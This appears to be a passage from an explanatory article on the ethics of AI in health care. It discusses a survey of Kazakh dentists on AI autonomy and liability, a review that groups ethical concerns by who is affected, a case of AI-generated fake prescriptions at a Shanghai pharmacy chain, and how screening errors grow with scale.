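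Less experienced dentists in Kazakhstan seemed more likely to favour low autonomy. Seven of the 15 with up to five years of experience chose it, compared with three of the 18 with more experience. But the researchers made 71 comparisons by experience, and none remained statistically significant after they corrected for making so many.

The survey's question about responsibility is more useful because it was open-ended. It asked who should be responsible if the AI and the clinician disagreed and the patient suffered a complication. Of the 29 dentists who answered, 20 named the clinician, three described shared responsibility, and six gave other or unclear answers. Yet 20 of the 33 dentists cited the absence of a legal framework and liability insurance as a barrier to using AI. Many seemed to have a view about who should be responsible but were not confident that the law would protect them.

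### Concerns arranged by who is affected

Ethical concerns can be classified without a scale of autonomy. *The ethics of AI in health care* (Morley et al., 2020), a literature review, arranges them partly by who or what is affected, from individuals and their relationships to groups, institutions and society. For example, a wrong diagnosis may harm one patient, and a model that works poorly for an ethnic minority harms a group. If doctors stop explaining their decisions because they rely on software, their relationships with patients may suffer.

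This arrangement makes it easier to see harms that spread. According to Zhang, a pharmacy chain in Shanghai used AI to generate 350 fake prescriptions for human albumin, a blood protein, in four days. One false prescription could harm the person who takes the drug, and hundreds could make people doubt prescriptions in general, even if the AI's autonomy stayed the same throughout.

Even without fraud, an ethical concern can change with the number of people tested. Suppose a screening program misses one case of disease in every 100. A clinic that tests 200 people with the disease would miss about two of them, and a national health service that tests 200,000 would miss about 2,000. The clinic might be able to find its two patients at their next appointments, while the health service would face a public-health problem. The program would have the same autonomy level in both places, whether the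 autonomy scale had two levels or ten.
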